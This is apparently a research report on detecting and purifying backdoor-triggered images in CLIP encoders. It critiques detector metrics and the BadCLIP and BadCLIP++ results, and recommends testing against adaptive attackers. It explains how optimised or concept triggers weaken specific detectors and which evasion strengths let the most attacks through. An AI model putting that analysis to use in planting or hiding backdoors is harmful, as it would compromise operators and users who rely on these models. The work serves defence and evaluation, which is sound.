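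Flagging every image gives a TPR of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence $\pi$, so the F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, or 0.667 at 50% prevalence. Paper Notes lists average F1 scores from the Subspace Detection tests on ImageNet-1K of 0.668 for STRIP, 0.686 for paraphrasing, 0.690 for translation, 0.696 for SCALE-UP and 0.697 for font changes. STRIP's F1 looks respectable even though it ranked the images slightly worse than guessing in these tests.

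Paper Notes does not give the prevalence of triggered images in these tests, but it was probably about 50%. At 30% prevalence, flagging every image would give an F1 of only 0.462, and a detector with STRIP's AUROC would be very unlikely to average 0.668. The thresholds for these detectors also seem to have been loose enough to flag almost everything, since a detector no better than chance with an FPR of 5% catches 5% of triggered images and has an F1 of only 0.09 at 50% prevalence.

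Subspace Detection averaged an F1 of 0.913, far better than flagging every image. A TPR of 91.3% and an FPR of 8.7%, for example, would give this F1 at 50% prevalence. The table shows how the F1 would change with prevalence if those rates stayed the same.

| Prevalence | F1 from flagging everything | F1 with TPR 91.3% and FPR 8.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.913 |
| 30% | 0.462 | 0.863 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.512 |
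| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.021 |

AUROC avoids this problem but averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept. The next table compares three hypothetical detectors, all with an AUROC of 0.95.

| Scores | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of triggered images score above every clean image, and the rest are mixed in with the clean ones | 90% | 91% |
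| Clean and triggered scores follow two bell curves of equal width | 50% | 75% |
| 5% of clean images score above every triggered image, and the rest score below | 0% | 100% |

The last row could describe a detector that reacts strongly to screenshots. It is useless at an FPR of 1% and perfect at 5%, yet it has the same AUROC as the detector in the first row. Niu and colleagues report only AUROC, so we cannot tell from their results which of the three detectors BDetCLIP resembles. If BDetCLIP's scores follow bell curves, it would catch about half of the triggered images at an FPR of 1% for the banana target, where its AUROC averaged 0.946.

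*When Modalities Fail to Tango* reports an average AUROC of 0.987 for its search for poisoned training pairs, but catching every poisoned pair meant wrongly flagging 5.79% of the clean ones on average. At the 0.5% poisoning rate used in its experiments, only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. That is acceptable when cleaning a dataset of 3 million pairs, but it would be a poor result when screening images while users wait.

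### What a report on a detector should state

- The number of clean and triggered images in the test, which gives the prevalence and lets a reader check the rates. Huang and colleagues list 2,138 false alarms among 11,998 clean images for BackdoorIDS on the Drupe attack. That is an FPR of 17.8%, while their main results give 19.2%.
- The TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% and 0.1%, with a threshold set beforehand on separate clean images. A single pair of rates at an FPR of 26% is of little use to an operator who can tolerate 1%.
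- Results for several target classes, including the worst. BDetCLIP's AUROC varied with the target class, yet Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS with only one target per attack.
- The FPR on images unlike the reference set, with the threshold unchanged. The AUROCs that Song and colleagues report for paintings and sketches show that Subspace Detection still ranks such images fairly well. They do not show how many clean paintings it would flag with a threshold set on photographs.
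- The TPR among triggered images that the encoder actually assigned to the target class, alongside the TPR for all triggered images. On the Drupe attack, BackdoorIDS caught 83% of all triggered images but about 90% of those on which the trigger worked. The attack success rate without a detector belongs next to these figures, because a high TPR on a trigger that seldom works means little. Images that really show the target class should be left out, since the encoder would give them that label without any trigger.

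## Testing a detector on triggers optimised to look natural

Most results so far come from meaningless triggers, such as a checkerboard or a faint wave. The encoder has to learn from the poisoned data to associate such a pattern with bananas, and detectors look for signs of that artificial link. An optimised trigger's embedding already lies near those of real banana photographs or captions, so the attacker has to change the encoder less and the triggered image shows fewer signs for a detector to find.

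### How resemblance weakens each signal

BDetCLIP relies on triggered images responding weakly to descriptions of objects. An embedding close to those of real banana photographs responds much as theirs do. In the earlier three-class example, a clean image scored 0.09, a triggered one 0.01, and the threshold was 0.05. Suppose an optimised trigger moves the embedding three quarters of the way from the meaningless point towards the real photographs. The score is a dot product, so it moves by about the same proportion, to 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.07. This is above the threshold, so the detector treats the image as clean.

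Subspace Detection measures how far an image lies from rewordings of its predicted caption. A trigger that resembles only one caption should still be far from translations and paraphrases of it. But if the trigger resembles photographs of the target class, it will also be close to other sentences about that class, as those photographs are, which makes it harder to detect.

Label stability could change in either direction. An optimised trigger may give the encoder such strong evidence for the target class that the label survives blending and STRIP still works. But if the encoder processes the trigger like ordinary content, the trigger may fade at a similar rate under every kind of corruption, and TeCo would then score the image as it would a clean one.

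Outlier detection fails when the reference set contains images of the target class. In the earlier example with embeddings on a line, the triggered image at position 8 was 6 away from its second-nearest neighbour. Adding photographs of real bananas at 7 and 9 reduces that distance to 1, no more than for the clean images. If the reference set has no banana images, the triggered image stays isolated, but so does any clean photograph of a banana that a user sends.

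In the extreme case, triggered images have the same embeddings as real images of the target class. A detector that scores each image from its embedding alone then flags the same share of both, so its TPR on triggered images equals its FPR on real bananas, whatever text or threshold it uses. An operator who knew the target class could flag everything labelled banana, with few false positives if bananas are rare in the traffic, but the operator does not know the target class.

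Detectors that use more than one embedding avoid this limit. A photograph of a dog with an optimised patch still shows a dog. A second encoder can recognise the dog, and the backdoored encoder's embedding reflects it again when BackdoorIDS covers the patch. Resemblance determines where the embedding ends up, but a small patch still has to override the rest of the picture to move it there.

### Two attacks with the same name

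Two research groups independently called their attacks BadCLIP, and results tables often list the name without identifying which attack was used. The attack in *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) changes the encoder. Its trigger is a small patch that the attacker optimises against both image and text embeddings of the target class, and it is designed to withstand detection and later fine-tuning on clean data. All BadCLIP results so far in this report are for this attack.

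*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on CLIP models adapted to a particular task by prompt learning. In this kind of adaptation, a small added network takes the image embedding and produces a few vectors, which replace words like "a photo of a" in front of each class name. The image and text encoders stay unchanged. In plots by Jindal and colleagues, the embeddings of triggered and clean images largely overlapped, but the vectors that the added network produced for triggered images formed one tight cluster. Those vectors shift the class texts so that the target class fits the image best.

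The trigger in Bai's attack is in the image, but the backdoor is on the text side, so methods that look for an odd image embedding, such as outlier detection, are unlikely to detect it. Because the encoders are clean, an operator can avoid the backdoor by discarding the learned prompts and classifying with ordinary sentences. The operator can confirm that the encoders are clean by comparing their weights with the public release. Flagging images on which the two classifiers disagree would also work as a detector and take little extra compute, though it would flag clean images too wherever the learned prompts improve the label.

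An operator can also scan the adapted model before accepting it. Jindal and colleagues' scanner, CLIP-Inspector, correctly classified 47 of 50 models that use learned prompts.

### Results on Liang's patch

Niu and colleagues tested four detectors on Liang's attack with banana as the target, then repeated the test after repairing the encoder with CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP fine-tunes a suspect model on clean image-text pairs, with an added loss that keeps each image, and each caption, close to altered copies of itself. This loss is meant to weaken the link between trigger and text. The table lists the detectors' AUROCs beside those for a plain patch with the same target and type of encoder.

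| Detector | Plain patch | Liang's patch | Liang's patch after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.732 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.510 |
| TeCo | 0.827 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| BDetCLIP | 0.930 | 0.694 | 0.909 |

The optimised patch hurts BDetCLIP and TeCo most, as expected from the argument above. BDetCLIP loses 0.236, and TeCo ends up slightly worse than chance. STRIP does best, though it is the weakest of the four on many other triggers. This is consistent with the patch being such strong evidence for banana that the predicted label stays the same after blending. But STRIP's scores vary too much between triggers to justify choosing it on this result alone.

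The AUROCs in the middle column are all too low for the detectors to be useful at a low FPR. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.694 corresponds to catching about 5% of triggered images at an FPR of 1%, and STRIP's 0.794 corresponds to about 12%.

CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate only to 90.2% but raised BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.909. Niu and colleagues call the combination the most powerful defence against this attack and do not explain the improvement. Fine-tuning may have pulled triggered images away from images of real bananas, leaving a link to the caption that works almost as well but looks more artificial. STRIP and SCALE-UP did worse after fine-tuning, which would fit a trigger that dominates the prediction less.

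The combination still lets many attacks through. If the scores are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.909 corresponds to catching about 33% of triggered images at an FPR of 1%. If the detector also catches successful and unsuccessful triggers equally often, about 60% of triggered images would still go undetected and be classified as the target class. At an FPR of 5%, about 36% would. The method also requires access to the encoder's weights in order to change them, so it can't be used on an encoder behind a hosted interface.

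Subspace Detection's result on this attack is less certain because it is not reported separately. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* tests seven attacks, including a BadCLIP attack on the encoder, and reports an average AUROC of 0.922 on ImageNet-1K. By the earlier estimate, the four attacks without separate figures, including BadCLIP, average about 0.89. The AUROC on BadCLIP could be perfect, or it could be as low as 0.567, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, if the other three had perfect scores. The average therefore does not establish that Subspace Detection beats STRIP on this trigger.

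BackdoorIDS catches far more of these images. On a ResNet-50 encoder, it flagged 93.1% of images with Liang's patch, but also 28.4% of clean ones. At that FPR, if scores were bell-shaped, BDetCLIP's AUROC of 0.694 would give a TPR of about 56%, and STRIP's AUROC would give about 72%. BackdoorIDS is clearly better at the one setting where a comparison is possible. But rejecting 28% of ordinary images would severely disrupt a service. A coarser masking grid reduces false alarms on this attack, but the published results for it cover only ViT-B/32.

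DetectViT has the best published result on Liang's patch, with no missed images at an FPR of 0.17%, but it works only on vision transformers. Both BackdoorIDS and DetectViT check whether one feature dominates the encoder, regardless of what that feature resembles. This probably explains why an optimised patch reduces their accuracy less than it reduces BDetCLIP's. The advantage is smaller for triggers that cover the whole image, since BackdoorIDS caught only 45% of images with an optimised blended trigger.

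### Results on Bai's learned prompts

Niu and colleagues also tested detectors against Bai's attack, using a vision transformer, the Caltech-101 images and the target class "Face". STRIP reached an AUROC of 0.987, BDetCLIP 0.977, SCALE-UP 0.976 and TeCo 0.428.

The version of BDetCLIP used in this test keeps the descriptions unchanged but replaces the usual sentence opening in the off-topic texts with the learned prompt vectors. The trigger barely moves the image embedding, so with fixed sentences in both sets of text, the score would be almost the same with and without the trigger. With the learned vectors, the trigger changes the off-topic texts but not the descriptions, and the difference between the two sets reveals it. To reach the 0.977, an operator therefore needs the learned prompts and the network that produces them, as well as the two encoders.

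The result gives little evidence that BDetCLIP is stronger than other methods, because STRIP did slightly better and SCALE-UP did equally well. It also covers only one target class on a small benchmark of easily distinguished objects. A reader who sees a score of 0.977 for "BadCLIP" in a summary of detectors should not take it as evidence about Liang's patch, on which the same detector scored 0.694.

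### Reading the BadCLIP++ table

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (February 2026) present a successor to Liang's attack and test it against five detectors: STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP and DeDe. They conclude that it reduces all five to near-random performance, but their numbers do not support this for BDetCLIP. If the conclusion were right, it would be the strongest published evidence against test-time detection for CLIP.

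The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the TPR as the threshold is loosened. A higher area is normally better, but the table labels lower values as better. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so its area is 30% when 30% of the images are triggered.

The area cannot fall to zero, because even the worst detector eventually flags the triggered images. The worst possible ranking puts every clean image ahead of every triggered one. Let $p$ be the prevalence and $r$ the share of triggered images caught so far. By the time the detector has caught that share, it has flagged a fraction $pr$ of all images correctly and a fraction $1-p$ wrongly. The area is the average precision over $r$:

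$$\int_0^1\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)}\,dr=1+\frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p}$$

For $p=0.3$, this floor is $1+0.7\times(-0.357)/0.3$, or about 16.8%. If seven clean images rank ahead of three triggered ones, precision is 1/8 at the first triggered image, 2/9 at the second and 3/10 at the third, averaging 21.6%. The average approaches 16.8% as the number of images grows.

BDetCLIP's area on BadCLIP++ is 17.41%, just above the lowest possible value and well below the 30% that guessing would give at 30% prevalence. BDetCLIP therefore ranked the images well but with the sign reversed, as if high scores were the suspicious ones. If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, an area of 17.41% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.10, or 0.90 once the sign is corrected.

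This reading depends on the prevalence, the share of images that carry a trigger. The paper gives it as 30%, both in its description of BDetCLIP and in its discussion of the whole table. The lowest possible area is 17.4% at 31% prevalence and 30.7% at 50%, so an area of 17.41% is impossible if the prevalence is above about 31%. The area does not rule out a much lower prevalence, and at 17% or 18% BDetCLIP would be guessing.

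Niu and colleagues tested four of the five detectors on the same type of encoder, with the same target class and number of poisoned pairs, so their results provide a second check. Each cell in the table below gives Niu and colleagues' AUROC, then Liang and colleagues' area under the curve, where both exist.

| Detector | Plain patch | Blended | Liang's patch | BadCLIP++ (area only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
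| STRIP | 0.772 / 36.7% | 0.111 / 21.0% | 0.794 / 52.4% | 19.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 0.737 / 50.6% | 0.692 / 45.1% | 0.669 / 45.9% | 28.3% |
| TeCo | 0.827 / 41.7% | 0.954 / 86.8% | 0.443 / 31.1% | 29.7% |
| DeDe | – / 81.3% | – / 27.8% | – / 75.2% | 26.2% |
| BDetCLIP | 0.930 / 18.0% | 0.932 / 17.8% | 0.694 / 17.6% | 17.4% |

For STRIP and TeCo, the area rises and falls with the AUROC. TeCo's area is 86.8% where its AUROC is best and near 30% where its AUROC is near chance. SCALE-UP's figures vary less but fit this pattern, with areas above 30% for all three of its AUROCs above chance. So for these detectors a higher area is better, as usual, and the label on the table is wrong. BDetCLIP is the exception, with areas of only about 18%, close to the floor, on the two attacks where Niu and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.93.

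BadCLIP++ has the lowest value in every column of the table. Under the paper's own label, that would make it the easiest attack for every detector to catch, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Read the usual way, the values make it the hardest attack for STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and DeDe, which fits the conclusion.

The description of the BDetCLIP test contains another sign of confusion about which scores are suspicious. It puts the threshold at the 85th percentile of clean scores and flags images below it, which would reject 85% of clean images. If the code treated high scores as suspicious, the same threshold would reject a more plausible 15%. The threshold does not affect the area, but this confusion would explain both oddities.

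The table supports part of the claim. SCALE-UP, TeCo and DeDe fall to about chance on BadCLIP++. The drop is most striking for DeDe, from 75.2% on the earlier patch to 26.2%, while TeCo was already near chance. STRIP does worse than chance, scoring 19.9%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.25. An operator who used any of these four as published would get almost no protection.

The table does not show whether BDetCLIP detects these triggers or misses them. The paper describes BDetCLIP's ROC curves on BadCLIP++ as close to the diagonal, but an area of 17.4% at 30% prevalence requires a curve far below it. Its six areas, including those for two attacks left out of the table above, all lie between 17.4% and 18.0%, which is suspicious because a detector that responded to the triggers should vary more from one attack to another. On Liang's patch, 17.6% implies an AUROC of about 0.88 after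 correcting for a reversed sign, but Niu and colleagues measured 0.694, which would give an area of about 21% with the sign reversed.

The score may have responded to something that all the triggered test images shared, such as a difference in how the code prepared them. Alternatively, the prevalence may have been lower than stated, with BDetCLIP performing at chance throughout, even on plain patches. The raw scores, or a single AUROC with its direction stated, would settle this. Until somebody publishes either, BDetCLIP's performance on BadCLIP++ is unknown. The table does not cover BackdoorIDS, DetectViT or Subspace Detection.

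### When the trigger is an ordinary part of the picture

Since 2025, researchers have also studied backdoors that need no added pattern. The trigger is a concept that occurs in ordinary photographs, such as a bicycle or a stretch of water, and the encoder matches any image containing it to the attacker's text. A detector that looks for a foreign pattern may therefore miss these images.

This kind of backdoor also blurs the distinction between clean and triggered images. If the trigger is a bicycle, a user can send a triggered image without meaning to. The operator's reference set, drawn from ordinary traffic, will then contain triggered images that human review no longer helps to remove, and these distort the threshold just as planted ones would.

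The signals should also weaken, though by different amounts. A bicycle that fills half the picture disappears gradually as BackdoorIDS masks tiles, so the embedding may change gradually, whereas a patch would make it change suddenly. Corruption degrades a bicycle in the same way as any other object, so TeCo has little to measure. BDetCLIP and Subspace Detection may still work if the embedding has lost the content of the photograph or matches only one wording, but a concept trigger does not guarantee either condition.

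Comparison with a second encoder looks more promising. A trusted model that has not learned the link still labels the image "bicycle" when the backdoored encoder labels it "banana". The comparison uses labels and embeddings, so it does not depend on whether the trigger is a checkerboard or a real object. However, as described earlier, two models trained on the same web data may have learned the same link.

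An operator can also look for such a backdoor in the encoder's results on labelled clean images, because here the trigger occurs in those images. Overall accuracy is too coarse for this. ImageNet has 50 test images for each of its 1,000 classes, so if the encoder classified every bicycle as a banana, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy on the bicycle class would fall to zero. If the trigger concept is a common background rather than a class, the operator can count how often the encoder predicts each class. If the background appeared in 2% of the 50,000 images, the encoder would assign about 1,000 of them to one target class that should receive about 50.

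### What a fair test against an informed attacker requires

None of the attackers above designed their triggers to evade a particular detector, though some aimed for stealth in general. When researchers have trained attacks against detectors such as SCALE-UP, TeCo and DetectViT, the results have varied with the trigger and the dataset, so a single failed attempt at evasion is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

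A fair test should assume that the attacker knows the detection method, its default settings and the likely list of classes. The operator can keep the threshold, the random sentences and the order of masking secret, since these are easy to change. The test should also cover two levels of access, because a detector may withstand web poisoning but fail against a dishonest publisher. Someone who plants images on the web can influence only the training data, while the publisher of a fine-tuned encoder controls the training itself and can optimise directly against the detection score.

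The attacker has to balance evasion against effectiveness, so the test should try several strengths of evasion. The key measure at each strength is the share of triggered images that both pass the detector and are classified as the target class. In this invented example, the TPR is computed only on triggered images where the trigger works.

| Strength of evasion | Attack success rate without the detector | TPR | Triggered images that pass and reach the target |
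|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% | 5% |
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Strong | 20% | 5% | 19% |

Testing only the first and last rows would show at most 19% of attacks getting through. The moderate attacker does much better than either, so a sensible attacker would choose that setting.

The researchers should set a new threshold for each attacked encoder, using clean images and the encoder as the operator would receive it. Training against a detector can also shift the scores of clean images, so a threshold carried over from another encoder could produce many false alarms or none. The researchers should fix all other settings beforehand, including the number of descriptions, the masking grid and the scaling factor, because tuning them on the attack under test gives the defender knowledge that no operator has.

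One attacked encoder is too few to test a detector on. If evasion succeeds on one encoder in five, depending on the target class and the random start of training, a test on a single encoder would miss the evasion 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for a test on ten.

Optimised triggers should also be tested on a clean encoder. A trigger that resembles the attacker's target, such as a banana, may sometimes fool one, and if the attack works equally well there, it is not exploiting a backdoor. The operator still wants to block such images, but detectors that look for planted behaviour can't be expected to catch them.

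The second check is the FPR on real images of the target class, reported separately from the overall FPR. An optimised trigger resembles these images more than any other clean images, so a detector may catch the attack only by rejecting them too. ImageNet's validation set is too small for this check because it has only 50 images per class, of which a detector with a 1% FPR would flag 0.5 on average. A few thousand photographs of the target class would give a usable estimate.

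## What to do with a flagged image

Once a detector flags an image, the system can refuse it, pass it to a person or a trusted model for labelling, or purify it and classify the result. Refusing is safest against triggered images, but every false alarm leaves a user without an answer. Purifying gives the user an answer, but it may be wrong, or it may still be the one the attacker intended.

### How purifiers try to destroy a trigger

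*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* presents ZIP, which blurs the image to break up a possible trigger and then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. ZIP treats every part of every image the same way and needs no access to the encoder.

Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox*, adjust the treatment to the trigger. In tests on ten attacks, they found that faint triggers stop working after a little noise, while the triggers that survive noise are easy to see. SampDetox therefore starts by adding light noise to the whole image:

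$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $z$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. A diffusion model removes the noise, and SampDetox compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. The model was not trained on the trigger and restores it badly, so the trigger is probably in the areas that changed most. SampDetox adds much heavier noise to those areas and denoises the image again. Yang and colleagues recommend 20 steps for the whole image and up to 120 for the suspicious areas. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a sinusoidal trigger, the light-noise stage alone lowered the attack success rate only from 98.5% to 92.3%, while both stages together lowered it to 11.0%.

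### Refusing and purifying on the same attacks

Huang and colleagues ran both purifiers on the five encoders they used to test BackdoorIDS, which flags an image if its embedding changes abruptly under masking. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy, in percent. For BadVision, the second number is a caption quality score.

| Attack | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox | Refusing what BackdoorIDS flags |
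|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.48 / 79.11 | 15.89 / 62.15 | 11.38 / 63.52 | 4.53 / 65.69 |
| Drupe | 83.05 / 74.99 | 21.22 / 61.97 | 14.37 / 60.89 | 7.59 / 55.95 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.61 / 57.48 | 48.26 / 45.22 | 32.18 / 48.98 | 6.92 / 42.49 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 99.99 / 61.39 | 54.68 / 47.54 | 46.57 / 49.34 | 4.12 / 46.92 |
| BadVision | 99.00 / 85.30 | 82.00 / 72.32 | 44.00 / 67.59 | 3.00 / 68.68 |

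Refusing gives the lowest ASR on every attack. With ViT-B/32 and Liang's patch, the attack still succeeds on about half of the purified images. But refusing only blocks the triggered images that the detector catches. When Huang and colleagues used DeDe as the filter on this attack, the ASR was 44.84%, about the same as with SampDetox.

Clean accuracy on ViT-B/32 is similar for all three defences when refused images count as errors, but the kinds of error differ. BackdoorIDS passes 74.24% of the clean images, and the encoder labels 63% of those correctly (46.92/74.24). ZIP labels every image and is right on 47.54% of them. BackdoorIDS therefore leaves some clean images unlabelled, while ZIP gives users more wrong labels without warning.

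Purifying only the flagged images could recover some of the accuracy lost to refusals. If ZIP preserves accuracy on flagged clean images as well as on clean images in general, clean accuracy rises to about 58%. But ZIP leaves the trigger working in more than half of the triggered images, so the ASR rises from 4% to about 57%. With SampDetox, the ASR rises to about 49%. Automatic purification is a poor replacement for refusal on this attack unless a further check follows it.

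### Why published purifier results disagree

Results for the same purifier can range from excellent to useless across papers. The table gives the ASR after purification on CIFAR-10 with a simple patch trigger, as reported by Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, by Yang and colleagues, and in *Lite-BD* (2026).

| Source | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.9% | 1.0% |
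| Yang and colleagues | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| *Lite-BD* | 100% | 98.8% |

The patch may explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues used a patch of only 2×2 pixels, which a blur easily erases. A larger or higher-contrast patch can leave enough traces for the diffusion model to rebuild it. *BadToken* (2025) reports that patch triggers on LLaVA were still recoverable after ZIP. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes this failure to ZIP treating every kind of trigger the same way.

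Image size may matter too. In Yu and colleagues' tests, SampDetox cut the ASR of a blended trigger to 0.7% on CIFAR-10's tiny images but left it at 97.7% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. With ZIP, the ASR on Imagenette was 4.6%.

Both purifiers work well on Bai's version of BadCLIP, the attack on learned prompts. On Caltech-101, ZIP lowered the ASR from 98.3% to 1.1% and SampDetox lowered it to 0.3%, with clean accuracy above 90%. These results do not carry over to Liang's patch, because Bai's trigger is a faint perturbation that light noise can destroy.

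SemPurify, Yu and colleagues' own method, is designed to keep more of the picture's content. Before blurring the image, it uses a separate tagging model to list what the image shows, and these tags guide the diffusion model as it restores the image. It left an ASR of 0.2% on Caltech-101 and 3.2% on a set of pet photographs, the lowest of the six purifiers tested on each dataset. Yu and colleagues did not test it on Liang's patch. It takes 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.0 for ZIP and 12.2 for SampDetox on the same hardware.

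A purifier can have a low ASR and still leave many images with the wrong label. DataElixir, another diffusion-based purifier, left an ASR of 2.5% on traffic signs with a patch trigger, but the classifier labelled only 41.7% of the purified triggered images correctly. The diffusion model also has to be trained on the kind of image it restores. Yang and colleagues tried SampDetox on photographs of faces with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The ASR was 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on faces raised clean accuracy to 88.6%. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on purified images from their own traffic, both clean and triggered, before using a purifier.

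### Repairing only the suspicious region

CLIPGuard, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's four-step purification method, changes only the part of the image that seems to contain the trigger.

1. **Mask.** It divides the image into a grid, blanks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves, $\Delta_i=\lVert f(x^{(i)})-f(x)\rVert_2$, where $x^{(i)}$ is the image without cell $i$.
2. **Segment.** In the cells with a large shift, it runs SAM, a model that divides pictures into regions with natural outlines. Skipping the other cells saves 60% to 90% of the segmentation work.
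3. **Score.** It paints over each segment $s$ in turn to get a repaired image $\hat x_s$, and computes

$$\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\rVert_2+\beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\big(\phi(x,t)-\phi(\hat x_s,t)\big)$$

   where $T$ contains the $k$ texts that best match the original image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

4. **Inpaint.** It fills in every segment whose score exceeds a threshold and sends the result to CLIP. Large images go through Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a neutral instruction to fill the gap with realistic background. Small images get a simpler fill from the surrounding pixels.

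In this invented example, $k=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$. The triggered image is a goldfish photograph with a patch whose target class is banana.

| Image | Segment removed | Embedding shift | Lost similarity to the top text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | the patch | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.70 |
| Triggered | the goldfish | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Clean | the goldfish | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
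| Clean | a water plant | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 1.5, CLIPGuard removes only the patch. With a threshold of 1.0, it also removes the fish from the clean photograph, so CLIP labels an empty tank. The score measures how much a region matters to the encoder, and the main subject of an ordinary picture can matter a lot. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say the method needs no clean data, but their threshold for a large shift depends on the dataset, so an operator would need clean images to choose it.

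The CLIPGuard experiments used ViT-B/16 encoders fine-tuned with a trigger on 10% of the training images. The test images came from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from Imagenette. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 93% to 99.9% of triggered images.

| Trigger | STL-10 ASR | STL-10 clean accuracy, before → after | Imagenette ASR | Imagenette clean accuracy, before → after |
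|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.90% | 91.13 → 86.34 | 4.13% | 61.56 → 57.28 |
| Blended | 6.19% | 90.56 → 84.32 | 5.92% | 57.70 → 57.62 |
| Physical object | 2.73% | 89.34 → 83.09 | 4.56% | 57.60 → 52.37 |
| Label-consistent | 1.05% | 89.14 → 82.03 | 2.10% | 56.17 → 51.50 |
| Liang's patch | 3.34% | 88.60 → 81.67 | 2.13% | 58.60 → 55.34 |
| Written words | 4.98% | 89.34 → 85.97 | 3.14% | 56.90 → 53.56 |
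| TrojVQA | 2.16% | 88.68 → 82.56 | 4.19% | 58.68 → 56.13 |

With CLIPGuard, the lowest attack success rate is 1.05%, for the label-consistent trigger on STL-10, where accuracy on clean images fell by seven points. Accuracy fell less in most other cases, so CLIPGuard seems to erase the main subject of clean images only occasionally. It may also remove legitimate text, such as a shop sign, because written words can mislead even a CLIP model without a backdoor.

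The comparison covers only defences that modify or retrain the model or adapt its prompts, and leaves out ZIP and SampDetox. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not report how many repaired triggered images got their correct label. The Imagenette accuracies of 56% to 62% are surprisingly low for ten easy classes and look more like results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

An 8-by-8 grid gave the best balance of speed and protection in tests, taking 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on Imagenette. A 4-by-4 grid was faster but left an attack success rate of 10.9% on Imagenette.

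### Triggers spread over the whole image

Blended triggers have the highest ASR against CLIPGuard on both datasets, but 6% is far lower than expected. Masking one cell at a time barely weakens a blended trigger, so no cell should stand out and CLIPGuard should leave the image unrepaired. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not explain the low rate. Perhaps a few regions of their pattern produced most of the effect.

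Results for an earlier method suggest caution. *Mask and Restore* (2023) presents BDMAE, which also locates the trigger and repairs the region around it. Yang and colleagues found that BDMAE left an ASR of 96.5% on a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues found 30.5% in a similar test. Until someone replicates the CLIPGuard result, an operator should treat a flagged image with no standout cell as possibly carrying a whole-image trigger, and either refuse it or send it to a purifier that works on the whole image.

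### Asking a person or a second model

A reviewer can label a flagged image without knowing whether it carries a trigger. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Suppose a system receives 100,000 clean images a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each flagged one. At a false positive rate of 1%, reviewing the false alarms takes less than three hours a day. At BackdoorIDS's 25.76%, it takes about 72 hours, or a full day's work for nine people.

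A wrong label alone doesn't show that an image is triggered. An encoder with 61% clean accuracy mislabels 39% of clean images, so the reviewer should record the correct label and check for a trigger later by examining many flagged images together.

A trusted second model takes fewer resources and can label flagged images directly, even if it is too slow or inaccurate to handle all the traffic. If the system needs an embedding instead of a label, Chen and colleagues' repair method can rebuild one from trusted encoders.

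### A routing rule with two thresholds

An operator can combine these options by refusing images whose p-value falls below a strict threshold and repairing the others that fall below a looser one. Each image's p-value is computed from clean reference images, as described earlier, so a low value is suspicious.

1. If the p-value is above 5%, pass the image.
2. If it is above 0.5% but no higher than 5%, repair the image and score it again. Classify the repaired image if it passes the second check, and refuse it otherwise.
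3. If it is 0.5% or lower, refuse the image or send it to a person.

The operator can use CLIPGuard's first step to choose how to repair a flagged image. If the largest embedding shift is, say, more than five times the median, the system paints over the region. Otherwise, it purifies the whole image.

The rule suits clean images because it repairs, rather than refuses, about nine in ten of those with a p-value of 5% or lower. Suppose a system receives 10,000 clean and 100 triggered images. It passes 9,500 of the clean images, repairs 450 and refuses 50. Of the 450 repaired, 400 pass the second check. Of the triggered images, it passes 15, sends 25 to repair and refuses 60. The repair disables the trigger in 20 of the 25, and the second check stops three of the other five. The numbers for the triggered images are invented, as is the number of clean images that pass the second check.

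| Policy | Clean images refused | Triggered images that reach the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at 0.5% or lower, pass the rest | 50 | 40 |
| Refuse at 5% or lower | 500 | 15 |
| Repair between the two thresholds | 100 | 17 |

The result depends on the purifier. ZIP left Liang's patch working on about 55% of images. At that rate, the patch would still work on 14 of the 25 images sent to repair. If the second check missed the same proportion as before, about 21 triggered images would reach the target class instead of 17. Without a second check, 29 would reach it.

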